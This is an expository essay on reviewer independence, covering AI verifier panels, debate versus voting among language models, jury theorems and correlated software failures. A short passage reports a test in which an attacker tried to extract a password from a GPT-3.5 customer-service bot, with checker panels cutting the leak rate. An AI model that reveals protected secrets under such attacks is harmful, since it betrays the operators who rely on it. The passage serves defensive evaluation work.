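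Brilliant argues that a fresh session of the same model should be a more independent critic because it doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the error. This is plausible, but the effect of "Wait" shows that a model can also be made to reconsider without hiding its earlier reasoning. A fresh session also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Anthropic already uses this approach in *Math Olympiad*, an add-on for its coding assistant, in which fresh sessions attack a proof by looking for specific kinds of failure.

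Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, turn this kind of checking into a complete procedure, which they call Repeated Checking with Regeneration:

1. A language model generates an answer.
2. Several fresh sessions of the same or a similar model each receive the task and the answer, but not one another's votes.
3. Each of these checkers approves or rejects the answer.
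4. If enough of them approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer, the generator produces a new one, and the process repeats.

They tested it with two fairly old models. In the first test, GPT-4o-mini could nearly always solve a maths problem, but when they used a scripted reply to insist on a plausible wrong answer, it gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 runs. The checkers saw the problem and the final answer, but not the reply that had misled the generator. A single checker approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the correct ones.

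With six checkers, 15.6% of the 1,000 answers the system released were wrong. Each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In the second test, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5. The share of responses that revealed it fell from 22% to 3.2%, even though these checkers could see the attack.

Watts and Sokol say an answer needed four approvals out of six. Their simpler formula predicted error rates of 15.5% and 2.2%, but it gives those figures only if three approvals are enough. With four, it gives about 3.7% and 0.4%. The system therefore probably released answers with three approvals, and a stricter threshold might have done considerably better.

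The formula assumes that the checkers vote independently, and it closely matched the result on the maths problem, which suggests that isolation worked well there. But all the answers were to a single problem. In a mixed set, some problems would probably mislead most of the checkers and others hardly any, so the errors would coincide more often.

Watts and Sokol prove that the error rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises, provided that at least one good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. If a bad answer has the highest approval rate, adding checkers and demanding near-unanimity makes errors more likely, because the system will keep discarding good answers until the bad one comes up.

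### Hiding the author's working

The checkers in the maths test never saw the exchange that had misled the generator, so it could not mislead them. But an author's working can also contain evidence, so reviewers may sometimes need to see it.

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements for coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. A harness is the program that gives an agent its tools and decides when to check its work. In the designs relevant here, a separate critic started in a fresh session, ran its own tests on the agent's finished work and reported any faults, which the agent then tried to repair. Some critics saw only the task and the agent's changes, while others also saw the whole record of what the agent had done.

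One of their tests, VisualBench, has 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as making a playable game or a 3D product configurator. Human raters compared two versions made by an agent, one with extra checking and one without. They judged how well each worked and looked, without knowing which was which. The score is the net preference for the checked version, in percentage points.

The other two tests have automatic graders. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks by typing commands, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes real software bugs. Each score is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of tasks the agents solved when they had a critic. All the figures are averages over seven coding models.

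| Test | What the critic had to do | Saw task and changes | Saw whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBench | No required visual inspection | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench | Inspect the visual result | +23.8 | +21.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Start from the task alone | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Also consider the agent's claims | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Start from the task alone | +6.6 | +3.9 |
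| SWE-bench Verified | Also consider the agent's claims | +5.1 | +6.1 |

Hiding the agent's full record from critics helped on VisualBench, but most of the advantage disappeared when critics had to inspect the visual result. Critics with the full record may have relied on the agent's account of its work when they didn't have to look for themselves. On Terminal-Bench the full record helped, perhaps because it showed which commands the agent had run and which had failed. Results on SWE-bench Verified were mixed. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing critics only the task and the changes by default, partly because critics cost 29–43% more to run on the two coding tests when they read the full record.

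It makes sense to withhold the author's drafts from reviewers of a written proof. They lose little, because everything the proof needs should be on the page. But when a claim rests on an experiment or a long calculation, reviewers may need the record of that work to find out whether the author did it.

Separate critics also did better than agents that rechecked their own work, which gained only 2.7 points on VisualBench. We can't credit isolation with the whole difference, because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a different model from any of the agents.

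The study also compared separate critics with successive rounds of review, where the agent made repairs after each round. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of the tasks with one review, 65.8% with four separate critics and 66.1% with four rounds. The separate critics cost 19% less overall because the agent could deal with all their comments at once.

### How isolation leaks

Reviewers who never see each other's reports can still influence each other through the author, or through notes that the author consults. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, recorded this in an automated system that tried to solve an open problem in mathematics. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find what fraction the adversary can erase before the message becomes unrecoverable. Earlier work had shown that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

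In each of three runs, a language model, the prover, wrote attempted proofs. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed in parallel any attempt presented as settling the problem, and all three had to approve it. Another component read every attempt and review, extracted short results with their proofs, and stored them as lemmas in a library that all three runs shared and later provers could search.

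The panel rejected all 12 attempts that reached it. Of the 93 lemmas the system added to the library, 24 came from reviews of these rejected proofs. While showing that a proof fails, one reviewer had pointed out that an equation in it gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8. The system stored that correction in the library as a standalone result. A prover would find it there as an established fact about the problem, with no sign that it came from a refutation.

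Provers did receive these lemmas. Of the 1,469 answers the library gave them, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review, and 21 of the 24 lemmas appeared at least once. Of those 174 answers, 168 went to the run in which GPT-5.4 was the prover. None of that run's own attempts had reached the panel, so all the review lemmas it received came from other runs.

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm. Some of the lemmas were true but trivial, and the other 69 came from unverified proofs, so they were hardly safer. The route still matters because a reviewer's words can reach a later prover and shape the next proof, which the next reviewers read. Something similar happens in ordinary peer review when an author revises a paper to satisfy one referee before a second one reads it. Hiding the first report from the second referee does not remove its influence on the paper.

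The system could deal with the library by no longer extracting lemmas from reviews, but it would then lose any real results the reviews contain. Or it could label each lemma taken from a review with the argument it helped to refute, and show the label to any prover that retrieves the lemma.

Within each round, hiding the verdicts kept disagreements visible. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, each claiming that the answer is exactly 2/3. A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times. No expert has checked these proofs, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether a second session of Gemini would also have objected.

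Isolation also made it easier to miss a broken reviewer. In 10 of the 12 rounds, Claude returned an error or a response the system could not read, and the system counted this as a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, the panel could not have accepted even a perfect proof in those rounds. The runs finished normally, and the stored results looked like unanimous rejections. Reviewers in the same conversation might have noticed that one of them had given no verdict. When reviewers work apart, the program that collects the verdicts has to detect this. Xu and colleagues suggest that it record a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alert the operator at once.

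## What reviewers lose when they cannot talk

Isolation can protect reviewers from a faulty colleague's influence, but it also means that if one of them notices something that would change the others' minds, the others never hear of it. Premise 3 of the argument for isolation is that this loss is smaller than the gain from stopping endorsements from spreading. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the reviewers would have told each other.

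### A refutation in three parts

Suppose a long proof defines *a* = 2*n* and *b* = *n*² for a positive whole number *n*. Step 7 divides by *a* − *b*, and the final step relies on step 7 for *n* = 2. In that case *a* and *b* are both 4, so step 7 divides by zero and the proof fails. Three reviewers read the proof, and each notices one piece of the problem.

| Reviewer | What they notice | Why they still accept |
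|---|---|---|
| First | Step 7 divides by *a* − *b* | They assume that *a* and *b* always differ |
| Second | *a* and *b* are equal when *n* = 2 | They overlook the division |
| Third | The final step needs the case *n* = 2 | They see nothing wrong with that case |

If they vote in isolation, all three accept, so no voting rule can catch the error. If they talk, the first reviewer realises that step 7 fails at *n* = 2 once the second mentions the coincidence there. The third can then tell them that the proof needs that case, and the panel rejects the proof.

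Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, planted contradictions in large collections of software documentation and asked AI agents to find them. The agents could post short notes to a shared store and search it. At step 2 of one run, an agent noted that an installer had shrunk from 960 to 400 megabytes. At step 218, another agent read a passage that gave the new size as 720 megabytes, searched the store, found the note and reported the contradiction, which an agent working alone had missed.

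Qi and colleagues chose that case by hand, but they also measured the effect more broadly. Four agents running a small model found 10.0% of the planted contradictions when they could read each other's notes, and 6.6% when each could read only its own. The scoring did not penalise false reports, so we don't know how many mistaken objections the agents also raised.

### Objections and approvals

One failed step is enough to break an argument, so a reviewer can check an objection by looking at the step it identifies. If they hear "step 7 fails for *n* = 2", they can put 2 into the formula and see whether it does. An argument is sound only if every step holds, so to check a verdict of "looks correct" they would have to read the whole proof, which they had to do anyway.

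Reviewers therefore have to take an approval on trust, but they can often test an objection. A mathematician in 1890 could carry out the two colour exchanges on Heawood's map and see them interfere, but could not test Cayley's support for Kempe's proof in a comparable way. Cascades start when people rely on verdicts they can't check, so an objection that anyone can check is much less likely to start one.

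Some objections are harder to test, and even a specific, persuasive one can be wrong. "The author has not justified step 7" calls for judgment, and "this method could never work" may be harder to check than the proof.

In the earlier example of three reviewers with independent errors, a panel that rejects an argument whenever any reviewer objects accepts far fewer flawed arguments than one that uses majority rule, but it rejects about ten times as many sound ones.

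Suppose the reviewers read separately, then discuss every argument that at least one of them objects to. They would do better than majority rule at both catching flawed arguments and accepting sound ones if they rejected more than about 81% of the flawed arguments they discussed and fewer than about 10% of the sound ones. The first target looks easy when the objection is as plain as a division by zero. To meet the second, they must be good at recognizing false objections.

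Discussion can correct a false objection. In another of Qi and colleagues' cases, four agents had to identify a poet from several clues, including one about where he died. One agent ruled out the right poet because it checked that clue against his birthplace. A second agent found the objection in the store, checked the place of death and posted a reply, and two others used the correction in their answers. An agent working alone made the same mistake and never corrected it.

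Discussion can also spread errors. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard mathematics and science questions to teams of ten copies of a small language model. The copies either read each other's answers and reasoning before revising their own, or revised alone. The researchers measured how often other copies' reasoning overturned a correct answer, and the rate reached 70% in the worst case. Teams that shared their reasoning were never more accurate than teams that revised alone, and they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

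These agents saw only about a hundred words of each other's reasoning, which may have cut off details they needed to check it. The models were also small, and stronger ones probably defend correct answers better. Still, sharing reasons doesn't protect a panel from a flawed argument if the reviewers can't or don't check those reasons.

Reviewers may also accept a flawed argument after refuting a mistaken objection to it. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of test problems by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), includes critiques that correctly judge a computer program to be flawed but misidentify its errors. A panel that refutes such a critique might conclude that the program is correct, even though it has ruled out only one reason to reject it and has not yet checked for others.

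### What people gain from exchange

Experiments on estimation show that contact between people doesn't always make a group less accurate. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the candies in a jar. Each person first answered alone, then had two chances to revise after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in a network.

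In 13 of the groups, everyone had four neighbours. The error of the group average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. Their answers also became less varied, as in the experiment by Lorenz and co-workers, but here the average moved closer to the truth.

In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) attribute the improvement to the more accurate people revising their answers less, which pulled the others' answers towards theirs. The 2017 experiment also had groups in which 39 people saw only one central person's answer. Such a group improves only if the central person happens to pull the average towards the truth.

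Open discussion can resemble the second kind of group, because a talkative or persuasive member may sway everyone. Suppose five people guess that a jar of 100 candies holds 60, 70, 75, 80 and 165. Their average is 90, and four of the five guesses are below it. If one person picked at random dominates the discussion, the average will probably fall further below 100. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found that discussion helped or hurt depending on how the first guesses were spread, while exchanging only numbers had a steadier effect.

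These results apply most directly to reviewers who report how confident they are. They apply less directly to reviewers who raise objections, because averaging reviewers' judgments can't produce a counterexample.

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways the rest, using real reviewers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They picked 1,544 papers, mostly near the borderline, on which reviewers had already submitted differing scores. For about half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and for the others, the most negative. They then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in.

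The requests worked well enough to test the idea. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. If first speakers swayed the panel, acceptances should have been higher in the first group, but the 95% confidence interval includes such an increase only up to about one percentage point.

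This is good evidence that discussion doesn't have to start a cascade when reviewers have written down their own views first, though it provides no evidence that discussion improves decisions. In both groups, the reviewers' scores moved closer together while the average score barely changed.

Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a 2000 study by Hofer and co-workers, in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within each pair but not between different pairs. If discussion had moved the pairs toward the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

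### Debate against a plain vote

Researchers have tested discussion among language models mostly by having several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. Such a debate usually beats a single model, but a vote among the copies might have helped just as much without any debate.

Choi, Zhu and Li separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote* (2025). They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions and compared several forms of debate with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. The table gives average accuracy.

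| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting did better on average than every form of debate. For Qwen, though, voting's whole lead over the best form of debate came from one set of arithmetic questions, and the two were about level on the other six sets. It is safer to conclude that debate added little than that it did harm.

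Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model each agent's belief as a tally for each possible answer. When an agent sees a peer give an answer, it adds one to that answer's tally. Suppose every agent starts with a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that each gives the correct answer with probability 3/5. After an agent sees one peer's answer, its expected belief in the correct one is

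(3/5 × 4/6) + (2/5 × 3/6) = 3/5

Each round of debate may make the agent more or less confident. Choi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that it stays the same on average from each round to the next, so debate gives no average improvement.

The agents in this model count answers and never examine reasons, so the theorem covers the exchange of approvals but not of specific objections such as "step 7 fails for *n* = 2". To illustrate what a bias towards the truth could achieve, Choi and colleagues let any agent that reached the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. In one setting, accuracy on formal logic questions rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the answers, but reviewers who can test an objection have a partial substitute for that knowledge.

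In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when debate should beat a vote. Debate can correct a wrong majority if someone has the correct answer and the group recognises it. It can also produce correct answers that nobody had at the start. Together, these cases must outnumber those where discussion overturns a correct majority. In their tests, an older small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained nothing from debate, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently.

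With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers with the same computing budget. This newer result makes it harder to dismiss debate in general, but 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gain came from a single set of 60 questions about morals.

### Finding a proof and checking one

*When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a system for reviewing answers rather than producing them. Five agents separately analyse a proposed answer to a competition problem, then argue about it for up to five rounds. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports matching results and gives more detail, evidently from the same experiment.

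All five agents were GPT-5.2, but they had different instructions. For example, one solved the problem from scratch and another checked boundary cases. In each round, every agent had to respond to an opposing claim and carry out a new check. The panel accepted an answer only if at least three agents found positive evidence for it, so failing to refute it was not enough.

The test used 58 correct answers and 137 wrong ones. On average over three runs, a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 24.7 of the wrong answers, and the panel accepted 3.0. The panel also rejected fewer correct answers, 21.0 against 27.7. It still rejected more than a third of them, and Cheng and colleagues trace some of these rejections to the agents' incorrect mathematical objections.

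Discussion doesn't account for the whole drop in false acceptances. The panel made up to 25 calls to the model for each answer, while the single judge made one. If five separate judges had the single judge's error rates and made independent errors, their majority vote would accept only about six wrong answers. Sun and colleagues compared variants of their system and found that, beyond the effect of repeated checking, most of the drop came from the demand for positive evidence and the different instructions. A panel could use both without letting its members talk to each other.

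The evidence for sharing is stronger when agents are looking for a proof. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, eight agents running Claude-5-Sonnet had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem concerns polynomials whose constant term is an integer and whose other coefficients can be any fractions. It says that these polynomials, unlike whole numbers, which factor uniquely into primes, don't always factor uniquely into parts that can't be broken down further. For instance, the polynomial *X* equals 2 × (*X*/2), and *X*/2 equals 2 × (*X*/4), so one can keep taking out factors of 2 forever.

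One agent posted the part of the argument that rules out such endless factoring, and warned that Lean's simplification command alone would not prove an identity the argument needed. Another proved a fact about constant terms, and a third checked an outline that still had three gaps. A fourth agent read their notes, filled the gaps and completed a proof that Lean accepted on the third attempt. All eight agents submitted correct proofs, whereas a single agent and a group of four had both failed.

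Qi and colleagues picked this success from many runs. Sharing notes helped much less in a broader test on 100 theorems with four agents and a smaller model. Groups solved 42% of the theorems when the agents could read each other's notes and 38% when each could read only its own.

The agents could share freely here because Lean checked their work. Lean would have rejected a false lemma, so no agent had to judge whether to trust one. The scoring also counted a theorem as solved if any agent in the group solved it, so the group didn't have to choose between competing answers. Reviewers of a written proof have to judge its claims themselves and choose between conflicting judgments.

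Looking for a flaw in a proof is like searching for a proof, because a reviewer needs to find only one counterexample, which others can then check. Sharing partial findings should help reviewers find one. It helps much less with deciding that a proof has no flaws, because no single discovery can settle that.

### Talking without spreading approval

Premise 3 holds up well for bare verdicts, which reviewers can hide from each other with little loss, but it is much weaker for findings that others can test. Several compromises between silence and open conversation are meant to let reviewers share their findings while withholding their approvals.

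The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, controls when people learn each other's views. Participants answer separately in writing. A coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary, and participants may revise their answers over further rounds. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát compare early laboratory versions of Delphi to the experiments in which people exchanged only numbers, so the gains in 2017 are some evidence for the method.

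The written first round matters most for reviewing. It preserves doubts that a reviewer might otherwise suppress, and it lets the panel see later who changed their mind and why. The coordinator's summary has to include reasons as well as verdicts. If it gave only verdicts, the three reviewers of the proof with *a* = 2*n* would learn that everyone had accepted it and would probably stop checking it.

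A stricter version shares only objections, without names or vote counts. Reviewers can then test each objection, but they can still infer from an empty list that nobody has found a problem. The coordinator could avoid this by sharing the list only after every reviewer has recorded a verdict, or by adding a few invented objections, much as the FBI team proposed adding decoy fingerprints.

Sharing only objections would also fail on the three-part refutation, because no reviewer has an objection to share. Reviewers would also need to share checkable observations, such as "*a* = *b* when *n* = 2", even if they don't see how these hurt the argument. The lists would be longer and take more time to read, but the panel could piece together a flaw that no member has seen in full.

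Another approach is to let each reviewer hear from only a few others. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in models published in 2007 and 2010. In the models, scientists choose between a familiar method and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each tests the method they currently favour, shares the results with their neighbours and updates their beliefs. If everyone sees all the results, a chance run of poor ones can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer links settle on the better method more often, though more slowly.

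In 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication makes the community more reliable in only a small part of the model's parameter range. The problem has to be hard, either because the two methods differ only slightly, because the community is small, or because each test gives little data. Otherwise full communication is about as reliable, and it is faster.

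Something similar could happen in reviewing if an early report that step 7 is fine stops everyone else from testing it. Fewer links between reviewers would then keep some of them looking, which is worth the delay mainly when a flaw is hard to find. Reducing links may not be enough for language models, at least small ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each agent could read, and conformity was already high when agents could read two.

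## Why separate reviewers can still make the same mistake

Cutting every link between reviewers stops them from copying each other, but their errors may still not be independent, contrary to premise 4. For example, two students who never speak can get the same exam question wrong because it is hard, or because they learned from the same bad textbook.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority depends on independence. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published it in 1785. In the version that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give, an odd number of people vote between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem has two assumptions:

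- **Independence:** once we know which answer is correct, one person's vote tells us nothing more about anyone else's.
- **Competence:** whichever answer is correct, each person votes for it with the same probability *p*, which is more than 1/2 and less than 1.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1.

Suppose each reviewer is right 60% of the time. A majority vote among three reviewers is then right 64.8% of the time, among nine 73.3%, and among 101 about 98%. Each vote is like the toss of a coin that comes up correct 60% of the time. With many votes, the share that are correct settles near 60%, so it almost never falls below half.

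By this reasoning, a false proof in a journal with a few hundred mediocre but independent readers should almost never go undetected for eleven years, as Kempe's did. At least one of the assumptions must often fail.

### The arrows that isolation leaves in place

A diagram can show what influences each reviewer's verdict. Each verdict has a box, with an arrow to it from anything that influences it. The box at the top, for whether the argument is sound, has an arrow to every verdict because reviewers can to some extent tell sound arguments from flawed ones. If the reviewers can see each other's verdicts, arrows also run from one verdict to another.

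Keeping reviewers apart stops them from influencing each other's verdicts. But the wording of the argument, the examples its author chose, the textbooks the reviewers learned from and, for language models, the training data they have in common can each still influence several verdicts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be statistically dependent even when they don't affect one another. This can happen when they have a common cause, which is something that influences two or more of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who judge a defendant more kindly in sunny weather. Even if we already know that the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote to acquit suggests that the sun is out, which makes a second vote to acquit more likely. Similarly, a confident, well-organised style could lead separate reviewers to endorse the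 same flawed proof.

Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four possible meanings of "independent opinions" and prove what each requires of the diagram. All four require that no opinion influences another. The table applies them to reviewing.

| Kind of independence | Opinions are independent once we know | What else the diagram must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing in particular | The opinions have no common cause at all |
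| State-conditional | Whether the argument is sound | The argument's soundness is the only common cause |
| Common-cause-conditional | Every common cause | Nothing else |
| Problem-conditional | Every common cause, and whether the argument is sound | Soundness does not itself depend on two reviewers' opinions, or on separate factors that each influence only one reviewer |

Competent reviewers tend to agree because they respond to the same facts, so one rejection should make another more likely. A panel's verdicts therefore shouldn't be unconditionally independent.

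Condorcet's theorem assumes state-conditional independence, as does the earlier calculation that three reviewers all miss a flaw 2.7% of the time. The causal condition for this independence is very strict, because the argument's wording, examples and difficulty must each affect no more than one reviewer. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that such conditions have little real-world significance.

Isolation alone guarantees common-cause-conditional independence, which means that if we knew everything that influenced more than one reviewer, we would learn nothing new about one reviewer's verdict from another's. This guarantee has limited use because we rarely know all of these influences, and a theorem about correct verdicts must also account for whether the argument is sound.

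Problem-conditional independence adds that last fact, and it usually holds too. Dietrich and Spiekermann's exception involves two agents who each watch one suspect. The suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. If they did not meet but the first agent expected them to, the first suspect must have gone out and the second stayed at home, so the second agent expected no meeting. An editor creates a similar situation by giving two referees different halves of a proof. If the proof is flawed and the first half is fine, the flaw is in the second half, so an approval from the first referee makes an objection from the second more likely.

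### Right on average, wrong on this one

Isolated reviewers who all read the whole proof should err independently once we fix the argument and everything about it that affects them. We could then apply Condorcet's theorem to each argument separately, but only if reviewers were right more than half the time on every argument, however misleading.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. Nearly all jurors who are usually right will be wrong about this case, and any who get it right may just not have been paying attention to the recording. Brandon Mayfield, whose fingerprint closely resembled the one from Madrid, was in much the same position.

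Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to defend together, however we define the probabilities. If we average over many arguments, reviewers are plausibly right more often than wrong, but their errors coincide on the misleading ones. Their errors are plausibly independent if we consider only one particular argument, but then they may be wrong more often than right.

One reason to expect reviewers to be right more often than wrong on average is that someone who notices they are usually wrong on yes-or-no questions can improve by reversing all their answers. A reviewer can't do this for a single misleading argument, because they don't know that the argument is misleading.

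Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem that allows for misleading cases. Suppose every reviewer is right with probability *p* > 1/2 on easy arguments and 1 − *p* on hard ones, and that their errors are independent for any given argument. As the panel grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of arguments that are easy.

For example, if 90% of arguments are easy and *p* is 0.8, one reviewer is right 74% of the time. A majority of nine is right 88.4% of the time, and no panel of any size is right more than 90% of the time. Someone who knew only the 74% figure and assumed that reviewers err independently would expect a majority of nine to be right 94.3% of the time and a majority of a hundred to be right almost always.

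Larger panels still do better than smaller ones in this example, but that depends on how often reviewers misjudge hard arguments. Suppose 60% of arguments are easy and each reviewer judges them correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are slightly misleading and each reviewer judges them correctly 40% of the time. Overall, one reviewer is right 70% of the time and a majority of three is right 72.4% of the time. A majority of nine is right only 70.6% of the time, and the accuracy of very large panels approaches 60%. Adding reviewers beyond three helps little on the easy arguments, which three reviewers already usually judge correctly, and makes a wrong verdict more likely on the misleading ones.

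Jurors may also all be wrong because the evidence itself is misleading. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that the accuracy of a large jury approaches the probability that its evidence isn't misleading, even if every juror interprets evidence as well as anyone could. A written proof doesn't have this limit, because its validity is a matter of logic and an ideal reader could always determine it from the text. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, mathematicians who vote on a conjecture can still all be wrong, because real readers don't always recognise what follows logically.

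### When some flaws are harder to see than others

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without misleading evidence or shared training, simply because some flaws are harder to spot than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs that fail on the same input, and the same mathematics applies to reviewers who miss the same flaw.

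For each flawed argument *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible reviewers who would miss its flaw. Now pick two reviewers at random and keep them apart. For that argument, the chance that both miss the flaw is *θ*(*x*)². To get their overall rate of joint misses, we average this over all flawed arguments. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

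probability that both miss = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every flaw is equally hard to spot. Otherwise, two isolated reviewers drawn from the same population miss flaws together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

Suppose half of all flaws are easy to spot and half are hard. A reviewer has a 10% chance of missing an easy flaw and a 50% chance of missing a hard one. The average miss rate is 30% and its variance across flaws is 0.04, so two separate reviewers both miss a flaw 0.3² + 0.04 = 13% of the time. The table compares this mixture with a case where a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing any given flaw.

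| Outcome | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers both miss | 9% | 13% |
| Three reviewers all miss | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Majority of three miss | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| Majority of nine miss | 9.9% | 25.0% |

Going from three reviewers to nine hardly helps in the mixed case. Nine reviewers almost always catch an easy flaw, but each reviewer has an even chance of missing a hard one, so the majority also has an even chance of missing it.

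If one reviewer misses the flaw, the chance that it is hard to spot rises from 50% to 83%. This raises the chance that the next reviewer will also miss it from 30% to 43%, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other.

Shared errors can matter even when errors are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on only 2 in 10,000 inputs. About 99% of inputs cause no failures, but each of the hardest inputs causes 10% of the programs to fail. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would order five, but would actually need seventeen.

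The result is an average over many possible pairs of reviewers, and some pairs do better because two particular people may happen to have completely different weaknesses. It also assumes that both reviewers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods and showed that joint failures can then be rarer than independence predicts. For example, if one kind of reviewer misses some flaws 50% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, and another kind does the reverse, then two reviewers, one of each kind, will both miss a given flaw only 5% of the time.

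### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have relied on premise 4 to make software safer. In N-version programming, several teams work separately, and each write their own program to the same specification. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Here, each program is like a reviewer and each input is like an argument under review.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any reference books. Each program had to pass a different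 set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't weed out faults common to many programs.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the students' programs on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of another, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, recalculates the number expected from independent failures as about 127. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

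Some pairs of programs had strikingly similar failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed.

Knight and Leveson traced some shared failures to ordinary misconceptions. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, so the students' programs got borderline cases wrong. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably approve a program or proof that contained it.

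Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's. When asked in a questionnaire which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave similar answers, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) criticised the experiment for years. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few and that nobody had documented how the programmers were kept apart. They also thought the task was too small to allow for different solutions. They said that a UCLA study with stricter procedures had found only one pair of identical faults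 among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as UCLA's wherever anyone had published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 extra tests were only a check before the experiment began. The original paper had described the rules for keeping the programmers apart. Some of the programmers lived 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other, and every correlated failure involved programs from both universities.

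They also pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. This matters because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Two reviewers can likewise accept the same flawed proof for different reasons, as the three readers did in the earlier example when each overlooked a different part of a division by zero.

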